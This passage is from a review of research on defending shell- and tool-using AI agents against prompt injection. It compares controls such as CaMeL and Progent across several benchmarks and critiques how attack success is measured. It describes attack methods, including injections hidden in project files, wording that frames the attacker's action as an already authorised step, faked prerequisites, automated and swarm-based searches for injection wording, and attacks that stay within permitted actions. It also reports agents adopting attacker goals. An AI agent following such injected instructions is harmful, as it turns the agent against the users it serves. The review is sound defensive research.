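In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work entirely through a shell, the hardest kind of tool to write rules for. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up servers, and 56 attacks hidden in files, settings and program output. They adapted Progent and CaMeL to this setting and ran both on 200 attack cases for each of five models.

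| Model | Attack success, no control | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed, no control | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
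| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither control measurably reduced attack success on any model. The only clear change was that attacks succeeded more often with Progent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's baseline may be misleading, because Nguyen and colleagues attribute its low score in their main test to runs cut short by a spending limit.

These results seem to contradict almost everything the developers of CaMeL and Progent reported. The difference is partly due to how the systems were adapted, particularly CaMeL. Nguyen and colleagues considered the full CaMeL system too much to port, so they tested a version that is closer to an access policy, with no fixed program and no quarantined model. The agent's main model reads every file, including the injections, and chooses each command as it goes. Software then checks the command against a data-flow policy derived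 from the user's request.

The Progent version is closer to the original. It identifies which programs each command would run and where the command would write or send data, then blocks anything that isn't on a list derived from the task. But it replaces a blocked command with a fixed placeholder, whereas Progent normally tells the model why it refused a call so that the model can try another way. This change may account for some of the lost usefulness.

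The results also depend on the choice of attacks. None of the 20 attacks in this comparison steals data, so the test leaves out the threat that limits on data flow handle best. Many of the attacks make a small edit to a project file, such as lowering the project's version number, making a build script continue after errors, or disabling the checks that run before each commit. A coding agent usually needs permission to edit project files, and a list of permitted programs can't block the bad edits without also blocking good ones. Rules on file paths could protect the commit checks, but probably not a file that the task requires the agent to change.

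The biggest problem is how attack success was measured. A language model judged each run, with instructions to count the agent as compromised if it even partially treated an injected instruction as part of its task. An agent that attempts the attacker's command can therefore count as compromised even if the control blocks the command.

INFUSE also checks for concrete traces of the attack, such as an altered file, but the results for these two controls use only the judge. The judge flagged 8,573 of the benchmark's runs as compromised, and the check found no trace in 39% of those. Nguyen and colleagues inspected a sample of disagreements between the two measures and found that the main cause was agents adopting the attacker's goal without achieving it.

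The same measure favours defences that change what the model attempts. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, reduced attack success from 29.6% to 7.8% on the larger of two models. This is a real improvement in the model's behaviour, but comparing it with Progent's result is unfair to Progent.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own shell versions of the controls. For those versions, the evidence of lost usefulness is convincing, since Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with reported figures. Progent's effect on security is still unclear.

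The software around the model also affects the results. The team took 456 attacks that had worked in its simple shell agent and replayed them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the same underlying models, and only 22% worked again. Some of the drop is probably chance, since an attack that works once may fail the next time, but the result is a good reason not to apply one agent's attack success rate to another.

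### Attacks adapted to the control

Narisetty and colleagues tried to defeat Progent by attacking its weakest part, the model that updates the policy. To get that model to permit the attacker's action, their injection described the action as a routine step that was already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. The table shows averages over three runs on three of AgentDojo's four environments, with eight user tasks from each. Completion rates are for runs under attack.

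| | No control, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent worked well against the standard attack, but the protected agent completed far fewer tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls. The office environment adds nothing to the security comparison because the small model did not follow the injected instructions there even without a control.

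The adaptive result is hard to interpret because an attack has to succeed twice. Let *m* be the probability that the model attempts the attacker's call, and *c* the probability that the policy allows the call once the model attempts it. Then, roughly,

attack success = *m* × *c*

In the team chat environment, the standard attack gives *m* ≈ 58% and *c* ≈ 10.8 / 58.3 ≈ 19%. The adaptive attack, which disguises the injection, succeeded 4.2% of the time, but Narisetty and colleagues never ran it against an unprotected agent, so its *m* is unknown. If it persuaded the model only 10% of the time, *c* would be 42%, and the disguise would have made the policy more than twice as easy to get past. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording did make the agent less likely to obey.

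A stronger attacker would look for wording that persuades both models. Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written template on one weak agent, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish that Progent is robust. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its products on this kind of control.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for more effective injection wording and tested it against ten defences. The attacker starts with known injections and a list of how often each one works. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the list to guess what kind of defence is present and writes a new injection. The software plants this injection where the agent will encounter it during several user tasks, counts how many tasks it hijacks and adds the score to the list. This repeats for six rounds. The attacker is never told which defence the agent has and never sees its internal workings.

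With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the search raised attack success against PIGuard, a detector, from 0% to 28.0%. Controls on the agent's actions held up better:

- *DRIFT* went from 2.6% to 6.4%. It has a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, and an attacker can learn to write around that model.
- *Progent* was the only one of five defences with low initial attack success that didn't get noticeably worse. Attacks on it succeeded 7.7% of the time.
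- *CaMeL* and *ROPE* check where a value came from, so rewording an injection can't get it past either system if the policies are correct.

CaMeL gave the best protection overall but lost the most usefulness on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE cost at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. Progent's cost on AgentDyn was 47 points with GPT-4o, so any claim about how much usefulness a control loses needs to name the tasks. (The AutoDojo team isn't neutral either, since Ma also led the work on ROPE and two colleagues worked on DRIFT.)

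Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left unspecified. The standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of cases when the user gave every detail. The rate was 64% when the agent had to find a detail such as the payee in a file, as in the Project X task, and 88% when the user asked it to do whatever was on a to-do list.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in all three groups. On many of the most open requests, though, Progent and DRIFT did so by allowing only tools that read data. That stops the attacker from changing anything, but it also stops the agent from paying a bill on the to-do list.

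### Stronger attackers and newer models

The newest models withstand the standard attacks so well that tests using them no longer reveal much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams searched for an injection together, sharing notes and copying each other's best attempts. They had up to 320 tries per scenario.

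When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against another copy of itself, the target resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after the full budget. Kimi K3, a leading open model, resisted in only one scenario. The attacker's ability made a large difference. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, although one of them did in 8 of the 100 scenarios when it could read the target's reasoning.

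These figures probably overstate the danger to a real product. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model and gave the attacks harmless goals, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while the user books a tutor. A model may follow such an instruction and still refuse to send a password to a stranger. With those defences on and a different attacking model, a similar attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries.

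The study didn't test any of the structural controls or access policies described here, but it found that the strongest attacker was better at making its tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Such false prerequisites resemble the legitimate password requests in AgentDyn, and Narisetty and colleagues tried the same approach manually. Any control that lets a model approve new steps needs testing against an attacker that can fake a prerequisite well.

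Testing those controls on Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios wouldn't be enough, because every attacker goal there uses a tool from an area unrelated to the user's task. A policy that permits only the tools the user needs would block all of these attacks, however skilled the attacker. Its perfect score would be little evidence of how well it stops attacks through the tools it permits.

### What a fair comparison would need

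Tests comparing these controls should use the same model for each role across all controls, including the role of writing policies. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write Progent's policies, while Narisetty and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, so their results differ for reasons unrelated to Progent's design. The tests should also include both predictable and open-ended tasks, with separate results for each.

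The effort put into writing each policy should also be equal. The perfect score for hand-written rules on the Agent Security Bench showed that a person who has seen the test tasks can write rules that fit them exactly. A better test would give each team the same tool descriptions and amount of time, and keep the tasks and attacks secret until the policies were finished.

The tests also need to use the same simulated user for every control. Each control could be tested once with a user who refuses every request, once with one who approves every request, and once with one who makes mistakes about as often as real people do. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so if a control refers every attack to people like them, about 86% of the attacks will succeed. The results should show this along with the number of interruptions.

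In a test, the attacker should know how the control works and have time to adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues propose that the attacker not only reword injections but also forge the apparent source of data, mislead the person who approves actions, and look for leaks through side channels. Testers should also run each attack against the unprotected agent, to tell whether the policy blocked the attack or the attack failed to persuade the model. A program should then check what changed, so that a blocked attempt isn't counted as a successful attack.

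Even a good benchmark can't show that a policy matches what an organisation wants. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave that to a separate audit of the organisation's permissions.

The largest gap in the tests is attacks that use only permitted actions. Developers have often left such attacks out of their results because their controls aren't designed to stop them, and Narisetty and colleagues name them as their next experiment. A test could start from the calls that each policy allows for a task, *A*(*P*), and choose attacker goals that need only those calls. It would have to measure harm as well as the success rate, because sending a confidential summary to a stranger and sending it to the wrong colleague both count as successes but can differ in harm. The false budget figure in the Project X task is an attack that uses only permitted actions. Its success rate should be about the same with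 or without the controls and depend almost entirely on the model.
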